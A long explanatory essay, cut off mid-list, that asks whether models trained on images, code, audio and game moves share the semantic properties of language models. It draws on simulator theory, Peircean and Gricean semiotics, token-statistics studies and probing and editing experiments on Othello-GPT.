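# Do predictive models of images, code and games share the semantic properties of language models?

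## Predictive models as simulators, and the claim that the type of data does not matter

A predictive model learns from data to estimate which piece comes next or which piece is missing. Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, are the best-known kind, and they learn from text. Others learn from computer code, records of board games, pictures or video. These models can also generate new data of the kind they learned from, so some writers call them simulators. These writers often make claims about meaning too, for instance that a simulator interprets its input or can describe things that are not there. They based most of those claims on language models alone.

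The idea of generating by prediction is old. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how to estimate the probability of each next letter of English by counting short runs of letters, known as n-grams, and how to use those counts to write new text.

### Learning to predict, then generating

A model predicts tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word; in a game it may be a move, and in a picture it may be a small patch turned into a code. If each word in "The bishop took the knight" is one token, training turns the sentence into four exercises, such as predicting "bishop" from "The" and "took" from "The bishop". At each step, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gave "knight" a probability of 0.3, the penalty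 is about 1.20 (in natural logarithms); if it gave 0.6, the penalty is about 0.51. The program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty, then moves to the next example.

Training is "self-supervised", which means that the right answers come from the data rather than from human labels. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so training favours accurate probabilities over a confident guess.

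A second program generates text from the model's probabilities. Suppose that after "The bishop took the" the model gives 0.4 to "pawn", 0.3 to "knight" and 0.3 to all other tokens combined. The program draws one token at random in those proportions, say "pawn", and appends it to the text. It then runs the model on the longer text to get probabilities for the next token, and repeats these steps until the text is as long as desired. The result is called a rollout. Ordinary predictive training does not include this loop, so the model receives only text from the dataset and is never scored on the consequences of what it might have generated.

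Replace the words with chess moves and no step of the procedure changes. The case for ignoring the type of data rests on this.

Some image models work this way, generating one coded patch after another, but diffusion models work by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture and a network learns to estimate that noise. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, in steps that don't correspond to successive moments in the scene shown. Video models do generate a sequence of moments. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model trained on the shooting game DOOM to predict the next frame, so that a person can play the game through the frames it generates. The model runs at 20 frames per second on a single chip and stays stable over sessions of several minutes. Each new frame becomes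 part of the input for the next, much as each new word does when a language model generates text.

### Simulator and simulacrum

In September 2022, the writer janus proposed "simulator" as a general term for models that learn by prediction from self-supervised data, "invariant to architecture or data type", giving natural language, code, pixels and game states as examples. Earlier writing on AI safety had sorted advanced systems into types such as agents, which pursue goals, and oracles, which answer questions. In contrast, janus argued that GPT fitted none of these types. It had no goal that held from one prompt to the next, and it was not trained to give true answers, since the accurate continuation of a text full of errors is more errors.

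janus compared what such a model learns to a law of physics. The law says what tends to follow from what, and many different things can evolve under it. A simulacrum is one of those things: a character, a player or an object that appears in what the simulator generates. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, the rules correspond to the simulator, and a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, corresponds to a simulacrum. When a student fails an exam, nobody marks down the laws of physics, although those laws moved the pen. In the same way, janus argued, a wrong answer in generated text belongs to the character who gives it, and a different prompt may bring up a character who gets it right.

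*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) defines the simulator slightly differently, as the model together with the sampling loop and a user interface. Simulacra appear only when somebody runs it. This definition seems better, since a network that nobody runs generates nothing.

The category has fuzzy edges, as janus conceded in an appendix that compares ten systems on six properties. The first three are whether the system learns from unlabelled data, whether its training pushes it towards the true probabilities, and whether it produces rollouts. The other three are whether the simulator is distinct from the things it simulates, whether it is stochastic, giving probabilities rather than one fixed outcome, and whether it treats its input as partial evidence rather than as a complete state to which it applies fixed rules.

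| System | Self-supervised | Converges on true probabilities | Rollouts | Simulator distinct from simulacra | Stochastic | Input as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BERT (fills in blanked-out words) | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Behaviour cloning (copies a demonstrator) | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| GANs (a generator learns to fool a second network) | if conditioned | ? | – | yes | yes | yes |
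| Diffusion models | if conditioned | ? | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Learned model of an environment, in reinforcement learning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Game of Life | – | n/a | yes | yes | – | – |
| Physics | – | n/a | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Human imagination | partly | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SimCity (a city-building game) | – | n/a | yes | yes | yes | – |

Architecture and data type still matter here. Diffusion is a common way to make pictures, and janus's 2022 table gave it a question mark for convergence and no mark for rollouts. A next-frame model like Valevski and colleagues' does produce rollouts, so it is closer to GPT than the diffusion row suggests. GANs show that the training method matters too. The generator in a GAN never receives the real data, only feedback from the second network. janus mentions one that generated anime characters with their hands always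 hidden, because hands are hard to fake.

### What the definition leaves out

None of the six properties concerns meaning. The last, treating an input as evidence, comes closest, but a program can do this without interpreting the input. For example, a forecasting program can raise the probability of rain when a barometer reading falls without taking the reading to stand for anything.

The class of simulators is also very broad. In discussion of the essay, janus counted n-gram models, which are tables of counts, as simulators alongside GPT and the picture generator DALL-E. By janus's argument, such a table could in principle converge on the true laws of its data, given unlimited examples from every starting condition and long enough runs. Few people would say that the table understands what the letters are about. So if GPT or a chess model has semantic properties, they must come from how that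 particular model makes its predictions, not from its being a simulator.

Yet the essay relies heavily on semantic vocabulary. Training, janus wrote, pushes a model to reverse-engineer the "(semantic) physics" of its data. A page or two of text leaves most of the situation behind it unstated, and on janus's account a model can fill in details as the story needs them only if it models semantics. The essay also argues from the way words combine. A speaker can build an enormous number of meanings from a limited stock of words, so a model that has learned how to combine them can continue descriptions that nobody has written before, such as those of a person's thoughts or the contents of a room. It is a separate question whether moves, pixels or program instructions also combine this way, or have something that serves the same function.

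Other similar accounts depend more explicitly on text. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that these systems model text rather than language, and that ideal prediction would simulate every process behind a text: the physical world, the worlds of stories, and the minds of the writer and the implied reader. Only some of these apply to a list of chess moves, which has players behind it but tells no story and is not addressed to a reader.

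### Does anything step forward in time?

A reviewer on the forum LessWrong rejected the essay's main thesis. The reviewer defined a simulator as something that predicts a system by learning how it changes from one moment to the next and applying that rule repeatedly, and argued that language models probably do not work this way inside. One example is a text that gives a hash, a scrambled code computed from some string, followed by the string. The writer had the string first, computed the hash and pasted the two in reverse order. To predict the string, a model would have to undo the hash, and re-enacting the writer's steps would not help. The reviewer also expected much of a model's work on ordinary text to be plain problem-solving, as when an actor reads up on a period before playing someone who lived in it.

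Defenders replied that this objection misplaces the simulation, which unfolds in the generated text. Each appended token is one time step, the model supplies the rule for the next step, and the essay makes almost no claim about how the network computes that rule. The reviewer answered that this definition is so broad that nearly any system with a loop is a simulator, including AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches through future positions. A defender responded that nobody can give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and have it continue in his style, because its training rewarded strong moves rather than likely ones.

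The thin reading, on which "simulator" describes only the sequence of outputs, is the defensible one. But on that reading, calling a chess model a simulator gives no reason to expect that it represents the board internally.

*Heads or Tails* (2025) offers a stricter criterion. A system S counts as simulating a referent R for an observer O when O's model of R is a causal abstraction of S. Roughly, this means that the detailed states of S can be translated into the coarser terms of O's model in a way that preserves the effects of interventions. If we change something in S and translate the outcome, the result agrees with what O's model predicts for the matching change. The criterion does not depend on the type of data, but it does require an observer with a causal description of the referent. The rulebook provides one for board games, whereas nobody has a comparable description of the people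 and events behind a page of prose. This is a good reason to study games, even for someone who cares mainly about language.

### The separate questions

The question of whether models of other data share the semantic properties of language models combines several questions, and a record of chess moves can illustrate all of them.

- A sign is something that stands for something else to an interpreter. To a chess player, "Nf3" stands for moving a knight to a certain square. Does it stand for anything to a model?
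- The record never shows the board, yet the board determines which moves are legal next. Such facts form a hidden state, and a model's recovery of them from its input is state inference. To call this interpretation is to say more, namely that the model takes the moves to stand for something and can be right or wrong about it.
- Reference is the relation between a sign, or an internal state, and the particular thing it is about. An internal pattern could match the layout of this board and equally match every other game that reached the same position. What would make it about this one?
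- People speak of yesterday's game, of a move that nobody played and of matches in novels. Reference to what is absent, past, possible or unreal is called displaced reference, and it may ask more of a model than keeping track of the current position does.
- Somebody chose the moves. A model could predict better by estimating how strong that player is, much as a language model might estimate who wrote a passage.

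A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. For example, a model might track the board perfectly but hold no information about the player.

### Probes and interventions

Output alone is a poor guide to what a predictive model can do. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* argues that the claim that a language model cannot do something means only that nobody has found a simulacrum that can. The same problem arises with models of games. If a model follows a clumsy opening with more clumsy moves, it may no longer represent the board correctly, or it may be accurately predicting a weak player.

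Researchers therefore look at activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one fact from them. To test whether a chess model tracks what is on the square f3, a researcher runs the model on many games, stores the activations **h** after each move, and records what is on f3 at the time. The simplest probe multiplies **h** by a table of weights W, adds a constant **b**, and converts W**h** + **b** into probabilities for "empty", "white knight" and so on. The researcher then tests the probe on games that were not used to train it. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but a powerful probe may have learned to work out the board from leftover traces of the moves, so careful researchers compare the result with that of the same kind of probe trained on an untrained network.

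Even a sound probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. To test this with an intervention, a researcher alters the activations so that the probe reads f3 as empty, lets the network finish its computation, and checks whether the predicted moves change to fit the altered board. If the model stops predicting moves by the missing knight, the internal state was helping to produce the output. The criterion in *Heads or Tails* also calls for this sort of evidence, but the evidence does not by itself establish what the state refers to.

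### How language gets into data without words

Results about images, code and games are informative here only to the extent that language has not influenced the training data, which it easily can. Many image models learn from captioned images, so a distinct internal category for "dog" may come as much from the word in the captions as from the animals' appearance. Programs contain comments and descriptive English names such as `total_price`. Records of human games contain no sentences, but people chose every move, so a model can learn the players' plans and habits along with the rules.

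A model's earlier training matters as well as its last dataset. If engineers start a video model from the weights of an image model that learned from captions, language has already shaped the video model, even if its videos contain no words.

Models that learned partly from natural language still provide evidence, but they cannot show whether prediction alone would have produced the same result. The most direct evidence therefore comes from language-free models, which learned without captions, prompts, comments or any other natural language. Among game models, the clearest cases are those trained on randomly chosen legal moves, because this also removes the influence of human players. If a probe and an intervention show that one of these models represents the board, it can only have learned that representation from the order of the moves.

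## What words, program tokens, moves and pixels stand for

Whether "Nf3" stands for anything to a chess model depends first on what makes something a sign. The best-known general theory comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who defined a sign as something that stands "to somebody for something in some respect or capacity" (quoted in *A Perfusion of Signs*). If a walker sees smoke behind a hill and concludes that something is burning, the smoke is the sign and the fire is its object. Peirce called the walker's understanding the interpretant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* treats the interpretant as the most distinctive part of his account, because for Peirce nothing signifies until somebody interprets it.

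Usually only some features of a sign matter. A gardener can take a molehill as a sign of moles because moles make molehills, and the colour of the soil is irrelevant.

Peirce classified signs by how they relate to their objects, the things they stand for. An icon resembles its object, as a portrait or a geometrical diagram does. An index has a real connection to its object, as smoke has to fire or a weathercock to the wind. A symbol stands for its object by convention, habit or rule, as most words do. By 1903 Peirce doubted that pure icons or pure indices could be found, and he accepted that one sign can combine all three kinds.

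In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher H. P. Grice distinguished two senses of the verb "mean". When a doctor says "Those spots mean measles", nobody can sensibly add "but he hasn't got measles", because if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots never meant it. Grice called this natural meaning, and smoke means fire in the same sense. Natural meaning cannot be false, although a person who relies on it can be mistaken. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, but the conductor who rings them can be wrong about that. Grice called this nonnatural meaning, and words have it too.

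For Grice, a person nonnaturally means something by an utterance, roughly, if he intends it to have some effect on an audience and intends the effect to come about because the audience recognises that intention. Grice denied that a photograph of a man's wife in another man's arms has this kind of meaning when someone hands it to the husband, because it would make him suspicious even if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene can have nonnatural meaning, because its effect depends on whether the husband thinks somebody is trying to tell him something or is only doodling.

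### One example from each kind of data

**The word "tree"** is a symbol, because it neither looks nor sounds like a tree, and French speakers use "arbre" for the same plants. Its object is outside the text. The sentence "The tree fell across the road" can therefore be false, since whether the tree fell there doesn't depend on the rest of the text.

**The program token "x".** Suppose a program contains the line `x = 5`, followed by `x = x + 1`. The second line makes the machine fetch the stored value, add 1 and store 6 under the same name. Read as algebra, it would be false for every number. An instruction is neither true nor false, though it may fail to do what the programmer wanted. The name is conventional, since the program would do the same thing if the programmer had written `y` throughout.

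The software that runs such a program does not interpret it in Grice's sense, although programmers call it an "interpreter". Grice imagined a man who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt, and denied that the grunt means anything, because the man cannot control his response. A machine running code has no control over its response either. But the same `x` can have nonnatural meaning for a second programmer who reads the code to find out what the first was trying to do.

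**The Othello move "d3".** In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any line of opposing discs that they trap between their own. If Black opens with d3, a black disc goes on that square, and the white disc on d4 turns black because it now lies between black discs on d3 and d5. The move changes the position, and it is legal or illegal rather than true or false. It describes nothing outside the game. In another game, the same token can turn over different discs, depending on the position.

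A written move also records what was played. If Black played c4 and the scorer wrote "d3", the record is false, much as a sentence can be. A correct record fully determines the position, whereas even a long novel leaves most of its world undescribed.

A patch of a photographed tree is an index of the tree because light from the leaves fixed the pixel values when it struck the camera's sensor. The patch is also an icon if it looks like leaves, though a small square of mottled green may, on its own, look just as much like a hedge or a jumper. The patch cannot be false, but someone can mislead people by claiming that it shows a different tree.

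These differences matter when a model generates new data. A generated "d3" counts as a move if it is legal, and a generated `x` runs exactly as if a programmer had typed it. A generated patch can look just like leaves, but no light from a tree produced it, so it is an icon of leaves without being an index of any tree. A generated "tree" keeps its dictionary meaning, but on Grice's account somebody must also mean something by it on that occasion, and it is debatable whether anybody does.

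| Token | What it stands for | Kind of sign | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word "tree" | a tree, or trees in general | symbol | helps to describe a world outside the text | the description is false |
| Program token `x` | a stored value | symbol | forms part of an instruction to a machine | the program does the wrong thing |
| Othello move "d3" | placing a disc on a square | symbol; also an index in a record of a real game | changes the game it belongs to | the move is illegal |
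| Patch of a photographed tree | the leaves that the light came from | index and icon | carries an effect of the scene | a viewer misreads it |

### Semiotic physics

janus had compared GPT to the laws of physics. A few months later, participants in a seminar on janus's theory took the comparison further and proposed "semiotic physics" as a name for the study of how generated text unfolds. In this picture text tokens are the elementary particles, the model supplies the law that leads from each step to the next, and stories and characters correspond to larger things such as stars and snails. The word "semiotic" comes in through the readers: when people experience the output as meaningful, its tokens are serving as signs.

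On this account the interpretant belongs to the reader. *Not Minds, but Signs* (Picca, 2025) similarly holds that language models have no access to the objects their words stand for, and that meaning arises only when a person reads the output in some context. *On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) instead counts an image generator as an interpreter. In its scheme, the user's prompt is a sign, the generator's internal encoding of the prompt is the interpretant, and the picture is a new sign for a viewer to interpret.

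Jiang and Chen assume this without testing it. Their experiments compare an automatic judge of pictures with human judges, but don't examine whether the prompt stands for anything to the generator. Picca's argument applies better to words than to moves, because it relies on a model's lack of bodily experience of the things words are about, and access to an Othello position doesn't require a body.

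The mathematics of semiotic physics does not involve meaning. The "transition rule" is the model's probabilities for the next token, and multiplying them step by step gives the probability of a whole sequence. One proposition concerns "token bridges", paths from one token to another, such as "cat and a dog". If no token has a probability above 1 − ε, a path of *B* tokens has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*B*. With ε = 0.1 and *B* = 50, that is about 0.005. Without the upper limit, an endless run of zeros can keep a probability above zero if the chance of one more repetition rises towards 1 quickly enough. Readers found this error in an earlier version that lacked the limit, and both the error and its correction would be the same for throws of a die.

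In an experiment accompanying the proposal, the authors had a language model generate coin flips, with "0" for tails and "1" for heads, and blocked every other token. Unlike a fair coin, the model tended to keep repeating a digit once it had produced it four or five times in a row. A person who took each digit to stand for a fair coin toss would have no reason to do that, so the pattern of the text seems to have influenced the output more than what the digits were supposed to stand for. The authors did not describe the result in those terms.

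One commenter asked why the field needed a new name when "computational linguistics" already existed. The commenter granted that language models process code, mathematics and emojis as well as natural language, but objected that none of the analysis used a distinction specific to semiotics, such as icon, index and symbol, or sign, object and interpretant. The commenter also argued that a text model encodes every kind of sign as text tokens, and so turns them all into symbols.

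metasemi, who had written an explanation of the idea, replied that the name referred to a level of analysis below linguistics, closer to the study of how neurons fire. metasemi conceded that this might explain "physics" but hardly justified "semiotic". The remaining defence of "semiotic" was that the particles are particles of language, though metasemi noted that researchers usually call the numerical codes for such tokens "semantic". The commenter was not persuaded that the work resembled neuroscience, but came to find "semiotic" easier to accept than "physics", because models that also take images were starting to blur the line between symbol and icon.

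The complaint about the name seems right, but the claim that everything becomes a symbol goes too far. Turning a tree emoji into a numbered token removes its likeness to a tree, but tokenizing doesn't remove causal connections. The spelling "colour" is still evidence of where a writer learned English after a tokenizer has replaced it with a number. Likeness can also survive in the arrangement of tokens, as in a diagram drawn with typed characters, and Peirce counted diagrams as icons. Similarly, when a tokenizer converts a picture into codes, a code such as 5127 looks nothing like a leaf, but the scene helped determine it, and its place in the sequence corresponds to a place in the picture.

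Another commenter objected to calling each token a "state". A video frame can arguably be a state of the world it shows, and perhaps a sentence in a story can too, but a single word or patch is too small. How much of the sequence counts as the state also varies. The latest result is enough for repeated coin tosses, but someone writing out the digits of pi needs to know how many they have already written. The commenter suggested calling output a rendering of a state instead, since a storyteller may imagine a princess in a blue dress and never mention the colour. One of the authors replied that treating the token as the state made the mathematics cleaner, and that the rule for the next step could still depend on earlier tokens.

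The commenter's description is more useful for comparing types of data. The full list of moves in an Othello game determines the position, though a single move does not. A single frame of a shooting game shows far more than a word, but it leaves out what is behind the player and how fast things are moving.

### Comparing image tokens with words

Engineers often treat image tokens as if they were the words of a visual language. In *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024) tested how far this comparison holds. They used five tokenizers based on the VQ-VAE, a network that describes each part of a picture with a list of numbers and then replaces the list with the closest entry in a fixed codebook. The codebooks had between 1,024 and 16,384 entries. They read each picture's codebook entries row by row as a "sentence" and compared these sentences with captions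 in up to 36 languages.

The paper first tests whether image tokens follow Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is its frequency rank. The tenth most common word is then about a tenth as frequent as the most common. The results show that single image tokens do not follow this law, since most of them occur about equally often, although the paper's abstract says that visual languages do. The fitted curve gave a mean log-likelihood of −9.72 for single image tokens and −4.03 for words, where a value closer to zero indicates a better fit. For runs of three tokens, the values were much closer to each other, at −3.53 for images and −2.92 for text.

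The paper also reports exponents of 4.37 for single image tokens and 1.71 for words, and presents them as exponents of the rank curve. The image figure cannot be a rank exponent, because the most common code would then account for over nine-tenths of all code occurrences. Both figures make sense as exponents of the curve that shows how many tokens occur a given number of times. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (Park, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026) relates the two kinds of exponent by α = 1 + 1/*s*, where *s* is the rank exponent and α is the exponent of the other curve. This gives rank exponents of about 0.3 for image tokens and 1.4 for words. The low exponent for image tokens matches the even use of them that Chan and colleagues describe.

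The other main results concern predictability. Entropy measures the average uncertainty about a token, in bits. Huffman coding compresses a sequence by giving shorter codes to more frequent tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is left with at each token. The researchers measured it after fitting a grammar of nested phrases to the sequences.

| Measure | Words | Image tokens |
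|---|---|---|
| Entropy of single tokens | 8.9 bits | 10.7 bits |
| Space saved by Huffman coding, single tokens | 34.9% | 2.9% |
| Space saved by Huffman coding, pairs of tokens | 16.9% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity of the fitted grammar | about 25 | 595 to 739 |

Chan and colleagues concluded that image tokens have little reusable structure and probably no interesting grammar. The compression figures cannot support so strong a conclusion. As the paper notes, Huffman coding depends only on how often tokens occur, so shuffling the single tokens of every picture would leave the result unchanged. The perplexities do depend on order, but the image sentences were generally longer than the captions, which complicates the comparison. The fitted grammar also assumes that phrases nest inside one another along a line, while each part of a picture has neighbours above and below as well as to the left and right.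 The researchers suggested that a different kind of grammar might fit better.

New image tokens also appeared much faster than new words. Nearly every token in a codebook turned up within the first 100 pictures, whereas the number of different words kept growing, though more and more slowly. Part of this contrast comes from counting by picture, since a picture cut into a 16-by-16 grid supplies 256 tokens, far more than a caption does. A codebook also has a fixed number of tokens, so new ones eventually run out.

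The most relevant test of what an image token stands for used pictures in which people had labelled whole objects, their parts and the parts of those parts. The researchers measured how accurately each token predicted its most likely label. Depending on the tokenizer, accuracy was 4.2% to 7.0% for parts, 2.3% to 4.4% for whole objects and 1.5% to 3.7% for sub-parts. They concluded that image tokens mostly represent parts of objects. But a second measure, the share of uncertainty about the label that a token removes, was lowest for parts with all five tokenizers. Even the best accuracy was only 7%, so an image token does not stand for a wheel in the way that the word "wheel" does.

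Later work shows how much these statistics depend on how pictures and sounds are turned into tokens. *Improving Autoregressive Image Generation through Coarse-to-Fine Token Prediction* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced the codes in generated pictures with random ones from the same cluster of similar codes. The substitutes contributed similar visual information, so large codebooks contain many near-synonyms. Treating each near-synonym as a separate word makes the vocabulary look richer and harder to predict than necessary.

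According to *Taming the Entropy Cliff* (2026), large codebooks can leave almost no measured uncertainty about the later codes in a picture once the earlier ones are known. This is probably partly because few pictures in any dataset begin with the same long run of codes. An image token can therefore be hard to guess in isolation, as Chan and colleagues found, but almost completely determined by the tokens before it.

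Dividing up pictures in a different way reverses the result on Zipf's law. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) takes its "visual words" from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an input with a few active features out of a large set. Across seven collections of pictures, including birds, cars and food, the features closely followed a power law (R² of 0.917 to 0.973). Their exponents ranged from 1.20 to 2.32, above the value of about 1 typical of text, so their use was more concentrated than that of words. These features describe what occurs somewhere in a picture, while a VQ-VAE code must help rebuild one particular patch.

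Results for sound also depend on the tokenizer. *Analysing the Language of Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) reports that runs of three speech tokens have a word-like distribution, while single speech tokens compress less well than words. Park and colleagues then compared 13 speech tokenizers on three collections of recordings, with and without added noise. The choice of recordings explained little of the variation in any statistic. Tokenizer design and noise explained much more, and which of the two mattered more depended on the statistic. On clean speech, some designs that encode speech content had exponents close to that of words, while designs with a single codebook had exponents far from it.

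Word-like frequencies are weak evidence of meaning. Park and colleagues point out that power laws also describe city populations and internet traffic. Conversely, tokens can follow rules without having word-like frequencies, as the moves in Othello do. Sixty squares are empty at the start, and a game that fills the board uses each of them exactly once, so across many such games every move token is equally common. Huffman coding would save only about 1% on them, less than on image tokens. The rules leave almost no trace in these frequencies and show up only in the order of the moves.

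## How models trained on game moves recover the board

One Othello opening shows what a predictor must extract from the order of the moves. Black plays d3, which turns the disc on d4 black. Black now has discs on d3, d4, d5 and e4, and White has only e5. White must trap at least one black disc in a straight line between e5 and the new white disc. Only three squares allow this: c5 traps d5, e3 traps e4, and c3 traps d4. If the training games consist of random legal moves, the best prediction gives each a probability of one third.

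The token "d3" doesn't list the squares White can play next, and White's choice among them changes Black's options. After c5, Black may play b6, c6, d6, e6 or f6, whereas after e3 Black may play f2, f3, f4, f5 or f6.

Each move updates the position by the rule s(t) = f(s(t−1), m(t)), where s(t) is the position after *t* moves, including whose turn it is, and m(t) is the latest move. The function *f* adds the new disc, turns over the trapped ones and gives the turn to the other player. The legal next moves depend only on the position, so the order of earlier moves isn't needed to work them out. For example, the sequences d3-c3-c4 and c4-c3-d3 lead to the same position, in which White can play only c5 or e3.

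A good predictor of random play therefore has to recover the position, or at least enough of it to determine which squares are legal. But the equation describes the game, and a network need not compute anything in that form. It might instead use a separate set of shortcuts for each square and have no internal board.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* with a small GPT-style network called Othello-GPT. They were inspired by Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues, who found in 2021 that a language model trained on chess moves predicted legal moves accurately. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. It began with random weights, so it had no initial information that c4 is next to d4, or that the tokens referred to a board.

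The researchers trained one version of the model on about four-fifths of a collection of 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. They checked whether each version's most probable next move was legal in games it had not trained on. The version trained on random games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship version 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

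Memorising whole games cannot explain this. The researchers trained another version on 20 million games, leaving out all those that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. It still erred only 0.02% of the time. They point out that some positions from the omitted games may have appeared in training through a different order of moves, as in the example above, but the omitted sequences of moves did not.

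They next trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% error of linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer, which can combine activations non-linearly, reduced the error to 1.7% for the version trained on random games and 9.4% for the championship version. On an untrained network these probes were still wrong about 25% of the time, so their extra power alone does not explain the result.

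To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers edited it. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations **x** in small steps,

**x**′ = **x** − α ∂L/∂**x**,

where L is the penalty the probe would receive if the edited board were the correct answer, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit at each layer from a chosen starting point onwards, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still carry the original board. In one case that they show, the network restored the original colour of an edited disc one layer later, and stopped doing so only after further edits.

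Suppose that in the opening above, after d3, we edit the network's internal record of d4 from black back to white. On the edited board, c3 is no longer legal, d2, d6 and f4 become legal, and c5 and e3 stay legal. No real game can reach this position, since Black's first move always turns over a disc. A network that relied on memorized positions should therefore have no good basis for predicting these legal moves.

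Li and colleagues ran 1,000 edits that led to reachable boards and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The average was 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones, compared with about 2.6 if the edits had made no difference. The result for unreachable boards is more impressive because the training data could not have included examples of legal moves from those boards.

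The same method can show which squares a particular prediction depends on. In the model trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about which moves good players choose.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes depended on how the researchers had classified the discs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the version trained on random games. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's perspective, instead of labelling the discs black or white.

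The opening shows the difference. After Black plays d3, it is White's turn, and the black disc on d5 belongs to the opponent. If White replies with c3, that disc stays black, but it is now Black's turn, so the disc belongs to the player to move. An activation pattern for "mine" therefore corresponds to black discs on one turn and white discs on the next. No single linear direction can pick out black discs throughout the game, although a more complex probe can identify them by also using whose turn it is.

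With the new categories, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. With black and white as the categories, linear probes had reached only 75.0% and non-linear probes 98.7%. Guessing the most common state for each square at each point in the game was right for 61.8% of squares.

Editing also became simpler, because Nanda and colleagues added one vector per layer instead of adjusting the activations in many small steps. For example, they could add a vector in the "mine" direction for d4, or erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

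| Edit | Source | Average errors after the edit | Average errors if the edit had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable board | Li and colleagues | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable board | Li and colleagues | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding vectors | Nanda and colleagues | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Erase a disc by adding vectors | Nanda and colleagues | 0.02 | 2.73 |
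| Edit the board in the second half of a game | Nanda and colleagues | 0.11 | 1.99 |
| Remove the "just flipped" mark from a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 0.49 | 1.69 |

The last row shows that the activations also record which discs the latest move turned over, the difference between s(t−1) and s(t). Othello-GPT nevertheless computes the current board from the whole list of moves, not by applying *f* once per move. It has eight layers, which are too few to do that in a game that can last 60 moves.

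Researchers now understand part of that computation. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens, and in the first layer they pass on which squares the players have used. This is enough to identify empty squares, and a probe placed just after these heads did so with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads collect only the current player's moves and others only the opponent's, which fits the division into "mine" and "yours".

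### Other models and other rules

Othello-GPT is one small network, but the result has also been reported in others. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), Dean Hazineh and colleagues had already found a linear representation of the board in transformers with as little as one layer and one attention head, though it was stronger in deeper networks.

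In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven larger language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They used two versions of each, one already trained on ordinary text and one not. After training on the full set of random games, all fourteen predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time.

Pretraining on text did not help much. After training on 20,000 random games, every model except Mistral, six of the seven, did worse if it had first been trained on text. GPT-2, for example, made illegal predictions 32.4% of the time with text pretraining and 26.8% without it. The researchers suggest that what a model has learned from text may interfere with learning the game.

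Without earlier training on text, the models made errors 3.6% to 5.7% of the time after training on the full set of championship games, compared with 13.6% to 21.2% after training on 200,000 random games. Li and colleagues' championship version therefore probably had a higher error because it was trained on so few games, and human play may even have made the task easier.

Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves in a row. Even when trained on the full set of random games, the models included an illegal move in 2.8% to 6.2% of these answers. If the two moves had independent error rates of under 0.1% each, the figure would be below 0.2%.

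Yuan and Søgaard's claim of stronger evidence for an internal board is less convincing. The abstract reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", by which they mean that a model can find the right positions on a board without being shown one. But the alignment results compare the models' activations with each other, not with a board. After a linear mapping, the similarity between pairs of models was 69% to 97%. These models had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal predictions 27% to 38% of the time. Two models can evidently be very similar while neither has learned the rules. They also show examples in which the token most similar to a predicted move belongs to a neighbouring square. This suggests that the models learn something about the board's layout, but not which discs are on it.

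A stricter test is to change the rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, defined each game by a starting position, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for updating the board, the *f* of the equation above. They then trained networks of the same size as Othello-GPT on games from one or two rule sets:

- **NoMidFlip** differs from ordinary Othello only in that a move turns over just the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The games therefore agree until somebody traps three or more discs in a row.
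- **DelFlank** has a different start, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs, and removes trapped discs instead of turning them over.
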